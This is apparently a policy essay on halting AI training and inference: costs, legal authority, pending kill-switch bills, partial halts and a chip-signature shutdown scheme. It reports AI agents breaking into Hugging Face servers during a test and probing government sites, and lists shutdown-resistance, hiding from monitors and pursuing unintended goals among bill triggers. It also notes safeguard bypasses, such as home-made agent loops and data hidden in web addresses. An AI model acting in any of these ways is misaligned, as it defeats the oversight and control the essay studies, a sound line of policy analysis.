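Advance notice would greatly reduce the cost of a halt, especially in hospitals. With three months' notice, a hospital could put radiologists back on the night shift, and a software company could have its agents explain the code they had written. But notice would also give people time to download open-weight models or run their agents as much as possible before the deadline. A government that fears what the models might do next week can't give three months' notice, so the most urgent halts would cost the most per day.

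The availability of substitutes matters even more. Suppose a user would pay $124 a month for the best chatbot and $120 for the second best. Taking the best one offline costs that user only $4, and taking the second best offline costs nothing, but taking both offline costs $124. The loss from a general halt can therefore be many times the sum of the losses from halting each model separately. The survey is consistent with this, since the average user had 2.6 AI products and didn't value AI significantly more for having several. Because users can switch when only some models are halted, the June suspension is almost no guide to the cost of stopping every model.

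### Is the cost small compared with a catastrophe?

People who favour a halt can reply that even $1 trillion is little compared with the loss of a million lives, let alone everyone's. A simple version of the argument is that a halt is worth its cost if

reduction in the probability of catastrophe × harm from the catastrophe > cost of the halt.

If each life counts as $10 million, which is roughly the value American regulators use, the halt has to reduce the probability by at least these amounts:

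| Deaths in the catastrophe | Halt costing $100 billion (about a month) | Halt costing $1 trillion (about a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10 |
| 100 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 8 billion | 1 in 800,000 | 1 in 80,000 |

These costs are from the top of the US range. Including other countries might multiply them several times, and a financial crisis could add more. Valuing lives at a tenth as much would make each required probability ten times higher. Even with all these changes, the probabilities in the bottom row would still be tiny, and counting future generations would make them smaller.

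So the claim holds for the very worst outcomes, provided that the halt really does reduce their probability. That proviso is where most of the difficulty lies. The reduction depends on three other quantities:

reduction = *p* × *r* − *q*.

Here *p* is the probability that existing models cause the catastrophe if they keep running, *r* is the fraction of that risk the halt removes, and *q* is the probability that the halt causes a comparable disaster, for example by disabling cyber defences.

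If training has already stopped, *p* covers only the models that exist, not the more capable ones people usually have in mind when they estimate AI risk. Even the "low" risk that METR saw in Anthropic's July models could mean 1 in 1,000, well above some of the thresholds in the table. Companies have since built stronger models.

The fraction *r* is less than 1 because a halt would miss some downloaded, stolen and hidden copies. It also depends on what people do during the halt. A one-month halt prevents a catastrophe that would have happened that month, but the same models are just as dangerous when they are restarted unless somebody has made them safer or prepared better defences.

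Suppose *p* is 1%, *r* is 20% and *q* is 0.1%. The halt reduces the probability of a catastrophe by 0.2% − 0.1% = 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000. If the catastrophe would kill 100 million people, that is enough to justify a month's halt and just enough to justify a year's. If it would kill a million, the reduction is far too small to justify either. If *q* were 0.3% instead, the halt would make a catastrophe more likely, so it would be a bad idea even if it cost nothing.

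## Who could order inference to stop, and at what political cost?

Developers and cloud providers can stop both training and inference on machines they control. Governments have less power. The European Commission can take a model off the EU market, and the US government has used export controls to restrict access to two models. As of December 2026, no US law clearly lets an official order a company to stop running a model because it is dangerous, though several bills would create that power. Creating it looks like a small political risk, and even has Republican support, but using it on a service that people depend on could be very risky.

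### Who can stop a model today

A developer can stop its own training or withdraw its own service without anyone's permission, though it may owe money to customers with contracts. Every halt in 2026, including the one the government ordered in June, relied on the developer's control over its own systems.

A cloud provider can stop both training and inference by cutting off a customer's chips, and it doesn't need to know what the chips are doing. It normally does this under its own contract terms, but it probably wouldn't cut off Anthropic without a government order, because it would lose one of its best customers. Much of the $895.4 billion that Anthropic has committed to spend will presumably go to companies that supply computing.

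The June order came from the US Department of Commerce, which licenses exports of sensitive technology. Under its rules, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's home country. The department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately, without the public consultation that new rules normally need. According to the legal publication Lawfare, the department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but this was the first time it had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

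Export controls restrict who can access a technology, so the June order stopped inference only because Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality. They don't cover training itself, since a company that trains a model in Texas and shows it only to Americans exports nothing. But they could still disrupt training, because many AI researchers are foreign nationals. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* reports that the letter easing the June order had to explicitly exempt Anthropic's foreign employees.

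Lawyers disagree about whether the export rules cover inference. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's argument that the rules offer a plausible basis but no coherent standard for when to use it. Customers of an online model receive text, and the weights stay where they are. An essay on the Harvard Law Review blog adds that the model's future answers don't exist yet, and that the department has said potential access to such material isn't a release.

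The department could have avoided this difficulty by listing model weights as a controlled item, but in May 2025 it rescinded the rule that would have done so. Even with that listing, a rule about copying weights would be awkward to apply to a service that sends users only outputs. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* treats weights and outputs as fundamentally different problems and says governments have largely ignored outputs.

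The export lawyer Dilyn Loveless sets out the government's side in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*. Loveless explains that export controls have always covered intangible technology and software. If officials thought a bypass could give foreigners new hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical merits later. This is a good argument for acting quickly, but it doesn't show that Congress meant export law to be used to shut off AI.

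Washington also has informal influence. A June executive order set up a voluntary framework for frontier models and explicitly ruled out mandatory licences, according to R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the export order made the framework voluntary in name only. A company that refuses a request now knows it might face a similar order. Outsiders can't tell how far this influence extends, because the government hasn't published the framework and it isn't clear which models it covers, as Conner (2026) points out in *The Many Open Questions*.

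The European Commission has a clearer legal basis. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It can require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Withdrawal or recall would end lawful supply of the model in the EU, but the same data centre could go on serving customers elsewhere. The Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission can't simply order a developer to stop a training run. It may also have no power over a model that an American company uses only internally.

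### What the bills would add

California came close to a broader rule in 2024, when its legislature passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown", which meant stopping a model's training and every copy and derivative the developer controlled. It covered both training and inference, but not copies on other people's machines. Operators of large computing clusters would have needed a similar ability to shut off customers' chips.

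SB 1047 would have required a developer carrying out a shutdown to take into account, as appropriate, the risk that the shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models rather than basing its rules on the risk of each use.

In July 2026 Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a federal bill that is mostly about inference. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), large AI companies would have to be able to stop a model's inference, cut off its users and shut it down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these steps after a "covered incident", which means one of four things:

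- the model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down,
- it does something its developer or operator didn't intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage,
- it hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown system, or
- it pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

The listed steps don't include training. The list isn't exhaustive, so a secretary might also try to order a training halt, but the company would have a good argument that Congress didn't intend to authorize one.

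The bill probably wouldn't have authorised the June suspension, because it is written for harm that has already begun and the June order was meant to prevent harm. Researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but the model hadn't done any of the four things.

It is less clear whether the bill covers the July break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's models did something nobody intended, but they were taking a test, and the bill excludes incidents during "structured testing". OpenAI could claim that exclusion, and the government could reply that Hugging Face's real servers were not part of any test. The bill's text is dated 13 July, a week before OpenAI connected the attack to its model, which may be why it doesn't settle the question. Lieu has since used such hacks to argue for passing the bill quickly (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026).

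In other respects the bill is fairly careful. Officials writing the rules would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and whether to require milder measures such as slowing a model down or moving its users to an earlier version. A company could ask the secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but the request would not suspend the order. The company could also challenge the order in a federal appeals court.

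The penalties look weak for a company of Anthropic's size. Defying an emergency order could cost up to $20 million a day. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter, so if an order threatened all of its sales, the maximum fine would be about 11% of the revenue at risk. The government could also seek an injunction, which would matter more than the fine.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three broader bills that were before Congress in early December. Each bill would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, but they treat training and inference differently.

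| Bill | Power over training | Power over running models | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed 2024) | Developer must be able to stop it | Developer must be able to stop copies it controls | Covered only the largest models |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not among the listed steps | Emergency orders to stop inference | Needs an incident first |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | No direct limit on training | Government can block dangerous models | No binding federal safety standards |
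| MONITOR Act | No direct limit on training | Approval before release | Aimed mainly at new models |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Limits on the growth of capabilities or on inputs to development | Tests before internal or public use; emergency halting orders | Most measures start after 18 months |

Of the three, only the SAFE AI Act clearly covers both training and inference. Its limits on "inputs" could presumably include training compute, and Hashim and colleagues think its rules on human oversight would in effect let the regulator ban fully automated AI research. It also covers internal deployment, which a rule about public release would miss. Its emergency power would take effect almost immediately, so for over a year the government could halt a dangerous model but could not yet limit how quickly companies built the next one. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI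 Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026) describes the emergency power as "targeted" and reserved for a serious and immediate danger.

Proposals in Congress have changed considerably in a few months. *Congress moves at tech pace* recounts that the FRONTIER Act began as part of a 269-page discussion draft. An earlier post on the same forum, *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, called that draft a "visibility" bill and not a "control" bill because it relied on published safety plans, incident reports and audits. The draft would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on AI development for three years. In September, Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to have the power to block unsafe models but still planned to override state laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). None of the three December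 bills would override stronger state laws.

Anthropic's position is less clear. After the June order, it said that governments should be able to block unsafe deployments, and Amodei repeated this in November. Between those two statements, Politico published a draft bill that the company had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might have made blocking a dangerous release legally harder than it already was.

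### Why a service in use is harder to stop

When a government blocks the training of a new model, the developer and its investors lose money, but customers keep the tools they already use. Halting inference takes away a tool from millions of people, who can name what they lost. People also tend to value something more once they have it, which psychologists call the endowment effect.

Businesses have a further reason to object because they build other systems on top of a model. After the June order, a legal note, Mondaq's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, advised companies to check their internal tools, sales platforms and code-management systems for Fable 5, and to consider disabling or rerouting those connections. A company that has to undo such connections also has a specific loss to claim in court.

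The withdrawal of GPT-4o shows that replacing even one model can start a backlash. In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o, an older model, from ChatGPT's menu. Users lost no money and got a model that OpenAI considered better, but many were furious. Some had built their work around the old model, and others had grown attached to its manner and described losing it as losing a friend. Within about a day OpenAI promised to bring GPT-4o back for paying customers.

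OpenAI made that decision for commercial rather than safety reasons and gave almost no warning, so the reaction may exaggerate how much people would resist a well-justified halt. In another way the reaction understates that resistance, because everybody still had a chatbot. OpenAI could also reverse the decision with little embarrassment. A government that had called a model dangerous would find it much more embarrassing to restore the model a day later because people missed it.

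Governments depend on these models too. In February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude after Anthropic refused to loosen contract terms that barred its use for domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. The Pentagon also labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court. R Street notes that the Pentagon had never before applied this label to an American company.

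Trump wanted agencies to stop using Claude immediately, but he gave the Pentagon and some others six months to phase it out. The June order gave Anthropic's customers no notice. The two orders had different purposes, and a tool in use across the military is harder to replace than a three-day-old model. Still, the difference in notice suggests that officials take the disruption of a sudden halt more seriously when it would affect them. A general inference halt would probably include military exemptions from the first day, and these might cover some of the most dangerous uses.

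Public criticism of the June suspension focused more on the government's conduct than on the lost service. R Street, which favours free markets, complained that the administration had imposed the kind of mandatory approval its own executive order had ruled out. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe models, but calls the suspension the worst version of licensing, arbitrary and after the fact. It also raises the suspicion that officials were more eager to punish Anthropic than worried about the model.

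No public evidence establishes the motive for the order. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the company received no clear reason for it, which left people to supply their own. The political cost of a halt therefore depends partly on trust, because even a justified order will look like revenge if the government has recently fought with the company over something else.

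Training halts have met less opposition. When OpenAI paused training in September, lawmakers and technical experts were already pressing AI companies to slow down, according to KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. But that pause was voluntary and lasted days. A compulsory pause of several years would have powerful opponents too, including investors, chip companies and anyone waiting for a medical treatment that better AI might help find.

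A visible disaster could quickly make an inference halt more politically acceptable. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government grounded all civilian flights for about two days, and most Americans accepted it. They could see the reason, and they expected flights to resume soon. If the government ordered an inference halt with no end date because of a test result it wouldn't publish, people could neither see the reason nor expect service to return soon.

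### What the polls do and don't ask

In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, and only 8% said too slowly. Hashim and colleagues mention another poll, commissioned for the publication Transformer, in which voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown. Politicians who call for slower development therefore have public support.

Neither question involves giving anything up, and someone can think AI is developing too fast and still use a chatbot every day. There doesn't seem to be a major poll on whether Americans would accept losing the AI tools they already use if that reduced the risk of a catastrophe. It would be a mistake to count the 64% as support for an inference halt.

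The nearest substitute is the survey by Brynjolfsson and colleagues. Half of users would have given up AI for a month for about $11 or less, so a short halt might bother most of them surprisingly little, but about 12% refused even $500. If that share holds for all 115 million American users, it comes to

0.12 × 115 million ≈ 14 million people.

Politicians would hear a lot from those 14 million. A minority that cares intensely often beats a majority that cares a little, because its members call their representatives, join lawsuits and change their votes over the issue. The survey didn't measure how they would react if the reason were safety, and some who would refuse $500 to give up access might accept a halt for that reason without payment.

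A better poll would ask separately about stopping new training, taking one dangerous model offline, and taking all AI services offline. It would name the tools each respondent uses and specify how long each halt would last. Campaigners would learn far more from the differences between the answers than from another question about whether AI is going too fast.

### What should campaigners demand?

Most campaigners have left existing services alone. In September 2026 a coalition organised by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked the Senate for binding safety standards and independent evaluation of models before companies deploy them, internally or publicly. Its members include the Future of Life Institute and Consumer Reports, and they didn't ask in their letter for any current service to close. Senator Bernie Sanders went much further that month with a bill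 to ban superintelligence permanently and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Even this ban is aimed at a future system rather than at chatbots already in use.

Demanding an inference halt could discredit a training pause. A supporter of a training-only pause can truthfully tell a hospital or a small business that it will lose none of the AI tools it has now. That would no longer be true if the campaign also wanted to switch off existing models. Opponents would then talk about stroke patients and undefended power stations instead of the next training run. They might do so anyway, but the campaign would have lost its best answer. Groups that joined for moderate reasons, such as consumer protection, might leave.

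The opposite worry is that a demand limited to training leaves a government without the powers it needs in an emergency. Lieu argues that existing models are already breaking into other companies' systems, and that a ban on future training does nothing about those models. Laws also take time to pass. If campaigners spend their influence on training and a deployed model turns out to be dangerous, officials will use whatever law is available, as they did in June. Their response may be too broad for most users, too weak against the danger, and easy to overturn in court.

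Much of this disagreement goes away if campaigners distinguish a standing power to halt a particular model from a demand to halt all models now. The two have very different politics. The AI Kill Switch Act has sponsors from both parties, and Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, has backed a kill switch for models that "go rogue" (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*). A voter who would hate to lose ChatGPT can still want somebody to be able to stop a model that is attacking a water system. None of the bills compared here would shut down AI services in general.

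Asking for a general shutdown of inference would probably damage the case for a training pause, but asking for an emergency power to halt it probably wouldn't. Campaigners who believe current models are already catastrophic have a harder choice, because an emergency power would leave those models running until an official decided to act. They could reasonably say so in public and accept the loss of support. Presenting a general shutdown as a small extension of a training pause would be worse, because a journalist's question about hospitals that use deployed models would expose the difference.

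An official with the emergency power to switch off any model can threaten to use it for reasons unrelated to safety, such as a contract dispute or an unwelcome answer about the president. The feud between the administration and Anthropic makes this easy to imagine. Campaigners who want the power should therefore care as much about its details as about getting it, including what evidence an order needs, how soon a court can review it, and when it expires. The Kill Switch Act provides for court review and a report to Congress, but sets no expiry date for an order. A company could spend months in court while its model stayed offline, and a government with a weak case might benefit from the delay.

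## Could part of inference be halted at lower cost?

Part of inference could often be halted at lower cost. If the worry is agents that break into computers, a developer can stop agents and leave ordinary chatbots running. If the worry is AI that speeds up its own development, a restriction can apply inside AI companies, where customers would hardly notice it. But these options only work when somebody knows roughly where the danger is. A government that doesn't know may have to cut computing power in general, which could cost almost as much as a full halt.

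O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment corrections*, sort a developer's options into five groups:

- blocking some users, or admitting only those on an approved list (an allowlist),
- limiting how often people can use the model,
- removing features or abilities,
- forbidding particular uses, and
- shutting the model down.

A developer can combine these five measures, for instance by letting outside auditors fine-tune a model while everyone else can only chat with it. All of them depend on the developer controlling access, so they do very little to limit the use of downloaded weights.

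### Withdrawing the newest models

Taking the newest models offline removes any dangerous abilities that the older ones lack. Customers return to the previous version, as Anthropic's did in June, and lose only the newer version's improvements.

Withdrawing a model causes the least loss when it happens early. Microsoft took down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues point out that neither had time to become part of many other products. Holding a model back before release causes even less loss. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic did this in November.

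Outsiders can easily see that a public model is no longer available, but it takes auditors to check that its developer has also stopped using it internally.

A trick that gets past one model's safeguards may also work on its predecessor, in which case falling back to the older model doesn't help. O'Brien and colleagues therefore include the option of withdrawing earlier versions too. Falling back also becomes less useful as open-weight models catch up, which takes roughly four to ten months.

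### Keeping chat and stopping agents

Stopping autonomous tool use would address incidents like the attack on Hugging Face, because a chatbot that can only write text can't break into a server by itself. OpenAI's September pause included such a stop inside the company. Most people could still do what they use AI for, such as drafting letters or translating. The stop would mainly disrupt programmers, companies with automated workflows, and security teams whose agents find and patch holes.

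Dangers that come from text alone would remain. For example, a chatbot could still explain how to make a pathogen, and a person could use that explanation to carry out an attack.

Providers can easily switch off their own tools, but customers can build replacements. A short program sends the chatbot a request, runs any commands in the answer, and sends back the result. To the provider, this looks like a conversation. Capping the number of prompts would help. In one of O'Brien and colleagues' invented scenarios, home-made agents are nearly useless because they hit an hourly limit within minutes, but they spread quickly when the company raises it. With a cap of 30 prompts an hour, few people would notice the limit, but an agent that needs 1,000 steps would take more than 33 hours. Someone could spread the steps over many accounts, so the provider would also have to check who its customers are.

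An order would also have to define "tool". Web search is one, and a program that sorts a hospital's brain scans without anybody typing a prompt arguably is too. A reasonable rule might allow tools that only fetch information and forbid those that run code, send messages or spend money. Even this rule would leave a small gap, because an agent can hide stolen data in the address of a web page it requests.

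### Keeping models out of AI research

Under a November 2026 rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses any new advanced model to help build more capable ones. This is the main current example of a restriction on how models may be used inside a company. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) reports that Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, and that Amodei thinks even a limited delay stops a new model from starting on its successor immediately. Amodei recommends a wait of 60 to 90 days, and the report attributes Anthropic's shorter one to competitive and investor pressure.

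During the wait, the new model can do other work and older models can carry on with AI research. How much the rule slows things down depends on how often new models arrive. Suppose a company finishes one every 90 days. Its newest model would then be unavailable for research for

14 ÷ 90 ≈ 16% of the time.

A 60-day wait would raise that to 67%, and a 90-day wait would keep the company's research permanently one model behind. This is consistent with Lifland's estimate that a 14-day wait would gain only weeks.

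AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland et al.) suggests a much longer wait, in which companies could do AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier. If a company finished a new model every 90 days, its researchers would be using one about three models behind the latest. The public would usually get a model before its developer could use it for research, the reverse of what happens now, which would give outsiders time to find its faults. The wait would also delay the use in AI research of any model clever enough to sabotage that research or pass its own goals on to its successor.

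To enforce the rule, auditors would read records of what the models did and decide what counted as AI research. The AI Futures Project thinks this is feasible after some trial and error. Some work will be hard to classify. An agent that speeds up a company's database may be helping customers, the next training run, or both, and much safety research also makes models more capable. So that auditors don't have to separate safety research from capabilities research, the group suggests reserving up to a quarter of each company's computing power for safety work and making the company publish the results and most of the code. Competitors could then use any capabilities research a company hid there.

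Customers would see slower improvement later. The loss to developers could be large, since Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they averaged from 2021 to 2025. However, code output isn't the same as progress, and a nine-month rule would remove only the most recent part of that gain.

The same group has a blunter option for emergencies, requiring companies to use their computing power only for outside customers. This would stop both training and the internal use that a training-only pause allows, while keeping public services running. Chips that customers don't need would sit idle. Companies would have to agree not to buy AI-generated data or train on customers' conversations. Otherwise, a friendly outside firm could generate training data for them as a paying customer. Companies could still stockpile data before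 the rule began, and their staff could look for cheaper ways to run models.

For a government that mainly fears AI research, this looks like the best trade-off of the partial halts. It does nothing about harm done by customers, who might include other AI developers. If the United States alone adopted it, the AI Futures Project estimates that China would take about a year to catch up. That is longer than the six months Scher and colleagues gave, because the AI Futures Project thinks much of China's progress comes from copying American models and methods.

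### Exempting essential services

Exempting critical services makes a wide halt less deadly. Before an emergency, the developer draws up an allowlist of customers, such as hospitals, emergency services and power companies, that keep their access when everyone else loses it. Most of the economic loss remains, because other customers account for most AI use.

The main difficulty is identifying the essential users. A hospital may buy its scanning software from a firm that rents a model from a cloud provider, so the developer sees only the firm or the cloud provider. O'Brien and colleagues think finding such indirect users may require identity checks and data-sharing agreements.

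Attackers can also go after the exempt accounts. In another of O'Brien and colleagues' scenarios, people use a leaked model to write prompts that defeat a second model's safeguards. The company running the second model considers keeping its approved customers online but decides that the attackers could break into those accounts, so it shuts everything down.

How safe an exemption is depends on the reason for the halt. If the danger is criminals misusing a model, exempting a hospital that uses it only to sort scans adds very little risk. If the model itself might be trying to escape, every exempt copy gives it another chance. Giving hospitals a narrower model, fine-tuned for one job and without tools, would reduce both risks. If a training pause also covered fine-tuning, someone would have to prepare these models before the pause began.

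### Buterin's switch for industrial chips

In *d/acc* (January 2025), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a standby ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for one or two years. He would support this if legal liability for AI harms proved not to be enough. The cut would give people time to prepare defences, and he thinks they can achieve as much in a year of emergency effort as in a hundred years of complacency.

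One way to do it is to register chips and verify where they are, so that authorities can find them and turn them off. His more advanced version works like this:

1. Manufacturers build a secure module into every industrial AI chip. Consumer hardware is exempt.
2. Each week, three major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties, each sign a digital permission.
3. A chip keeps running only if it receives all three signatures.
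4. The signatures are the same for every chip, so nobody can authorise one machine without authorising all of them.
5. In an emergency, the bodies stop signing. Within about a week, the chips stop.

The module stops a training run, a chatbot and a hospital's scanning program alike, because it doesn't check what a chip is computing. Buterin prefers this because he thinks rules based on training costs, such as those in California's SB 1047, go out of date quickly, partly because costs were already shifting from training to inference in newer models. The ability of AI models has depended on computing power through several generations, so he expects a limit on hardware to last longer.

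He also wants to prevent exemptions, because governments tend to exempt their own armed forces from safety rules and he considers militaries the most likely source of a superintelligence disaster. But a switch that can't spare the military would also shut off a hospital's model, unless the hospital runs it on exempt hardware. The version based on registering chips could spare both, so a government has to choose whether it worries more about cutting off hospitals or leaving military AI running.

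For customers of the big AI services, the signature version would be almost a full halt. The 1% to 10% that keeps running would be mostly consumer devices and older chips without the module, scattered among many owners, so the cost would be close to that of a full inference halt.

### How far back a cut would take the world

Suppose the world's AI computing power grows 3.3 times a year. (The forecast that Barnett and colleagues cite, tenfold in two years, works out at about 3.2.) A 90% cut divides the total by ten, so it takes the world back by *t* years, where

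3.3ᵗ = 10, and so *t* = ln 10 ÷ ln 3.3 ≈ 1.9 years.

A 99% cut takes the world's total computing power back about 3.9 years, twice as far as a 90% cut. Starting from December 2026, a 90% cut would return it to the level of January 2025, and a 99% cut to the level of January 2023, two months after ChatGPT came out.

AI itself would not go back that far, because algorithms have improved. If they improve threefold a year, an estimate Scher and colleagues cite, effective computing power for training grows 3.3 × 3 = 9.9 times a year, and the two cuts undo only about one and two years of growth. If algorithms kept improving at that pace during a two-year cut, the remaining 10% of chips would end up worth 10% × 9 = 90% of the original total. Algorithms would probably improve more slowly, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments. Under Tadepalli's formula, they would improve at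 about 35% of their former rate if research computing fell to a tenth, and the remaining chips would be worth only about 22% of the original total.

After the cut, people with access to the remaining chips could still run the best models of 2026, but in fewer copies. The 700,000 copies in the earlier example would become 70,000 after a 90% cut and 7,000 after a 99% cut. That would greatly limit what a swarm of agents could do, but a single copy could still help someone design a weapon.

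Even a 99% cut in chips might not prevent training. Epoch AI counts 20.2 million frontier chips. One per cent of that is about 200,000, and a frontier training run needs 10,000 to 100,000. An owner who gathered enough of the remaining chips in one place could still train a large model, so a government that wants to stop training should also ban it.

The growth rate also determines how soon the switch would be useful. If manufacturers put the module in every new industrial chip from today, and older chips kept running, the older chips would make up 10% of the total after 1.9 years and 1% after 3.9, ignoring consumer hardware. So the switch couldn't deliver a 90% cut until late 2028, or a 99% cut until late 2030. These dates are optimistic because the module isn't ready to manufacture.

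Switching the chips back on could be dangerous too. The AI Futures Project calls such unused chips "dry tinder" in an international agreement. If the total stock kept growing 3.3-fold a year during a two-year, 90% cut, it would reach 3.3² ≈ 10.9 times its original size. When the cut ended, available computing power would jump from 0.1 to 10.9 times its original level, a 109-fold increase within a week. Companies would probably buy fewer chips that they couldn't use, but even with no new chips, computing power would jump tenfold. Signatures that work for either every chip or none make a gradual restart difficult.

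Buterin accepts that his scheme has gaps and is a stopgap, since a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do now. Five years looks too short for training. If algorithms improve threefold a year and chip performance per dollar doubles every two and a half years, the combined gain over five years would be about 970-fold (243 × 4), but a frontier run uses at least 10,000 chips, each much faster than a laptop. Five years seems about right for running a model that now needs a few chips.

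### The options compared

| Option | Danger it reduces | What it leaves | Enforcement | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Withdraw the newest models | Abilities older models lack | Shared weaknesses; open-weight models | Easy in public, auditors for internal use | The difference between old and new models |
| Stop agents, keep chat | Unauthorised actions by agents | Harmful advice; home-made agents | Tool bans, prompt limits and identity checks | Lost programming, automation and security work |
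| Bar models from AI research | Faster self-improvement | Harm done by customers | Auditors inside companies | Slower future progress |
| Halt with exemptions | Most misuse through public services | Attacks through exempt accounts | Allowlists | Most of a full halt's economic cost, with fewer deaths |
| Cut computing power by 90–99% | Large training runs and swarms of agents | Small numbers of strong models | Chip registers or signatures | Close to that of a full halt |

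### What preparation changes

A government that hasn't prepared may have to choose between doing nothing and stopping nearly all AI computing. For a halt within the United States, the AI Futures Project thinks auditors inside the companies should be enough. For an international halt with no preparation, it expects each country might have to shut down the large majority of its GPUs, because rivals couldn't quickly verify anything milder. If countries had already altered their data centres so the chips could only do inference, public services might keep running.

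O'Brien and colleagues want developers and their safety-critical customers to agree in advance on *fallback systems* for when a model goes offline. The customer might keep access through an allowlist, drop to an older model, switch to ordinary software or bring in human operators. The contract would include this plan and a clause to cover developers who restrict a model for safety reasons. Having a backup can lead people to rely on AI where they shouldn't, and O'Brien and colleagues say that limiting AI's role in the first place would be safer for some decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons.

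Agreeing in advance on what would trigger a restriction saves time and arguments. In one example from O'Brien and colleagues, the trigger is clear evidence that someone has used a model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The company would call an emergency meeting, keep only safety-critical customers on the model, and move everyone else to the previous one until it fixed the problem. Automatic triggers suit harms that happen too fast for a meeting, such as the theft of a model's weights. People also need the power to act when no trigger has fired, because nobody can list every danger beforehand. O'Brien and colleagues mention Toyota's factories, where any worker on the line can stop production by pulling a cord.

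*Rehearsals* show whether the plan works. OpenAI's automatic shutdown failed in September, a fault that a drill might have found. A hospital could turn off its scanning model for one shift a month, with extra staff on hand, and learn how long the queue gets. Companies should also practise without their senior managers, since an emergency may happen while they are away.

Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement*, reports that Anthropic wants AI companies, including itself, to prepare for a coordinated slowdown. The AI Futures Project recommends piloting its proposals now and choosing auditors before anyone needs them. Barnett and colleagues also want fail-safes in power grids, stock markets and supply chains to contain failures that AI causes. These might also help with failures caused by the sudden loss of AI.

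### The dangers of a standing switch

An official with the power to switch off individual models could abuse it to target one company, which Buterin's signatures don't allow. The AI Futures Project similarly argues that limits on computing power apply equally to every frontier company, while a regulator who scores each company's risk has more room to punish an enemy.

But a switch that affects everyone is a bigger prize. Because every chip needs all three signatures, any one of the three bodies could halt the world's industrial AI, or threaten to halt it unless it got something in return. So could a hacker who stopped one of them from signing. Simple breakdowns matter too. If each body independently had a 0.1% chance of failing to sign in any given week, the chance of at least one accidental halt in a year would be

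1 − 0.999¹⁵⁶ ≈ 14%.

If two signatures out of three were enough, the chance of an accidental halt would fall to about 1 in 6,400. But two bodies would then have to agree to order a halt, and an attacker who wanted to keep the chips running during a halt would need to steal only two keys instead of three. A grace period of a few weeks would prevent most accidental halts without reducing the number of signatures required, but it would let a dangerous model run for a few weeks longer.
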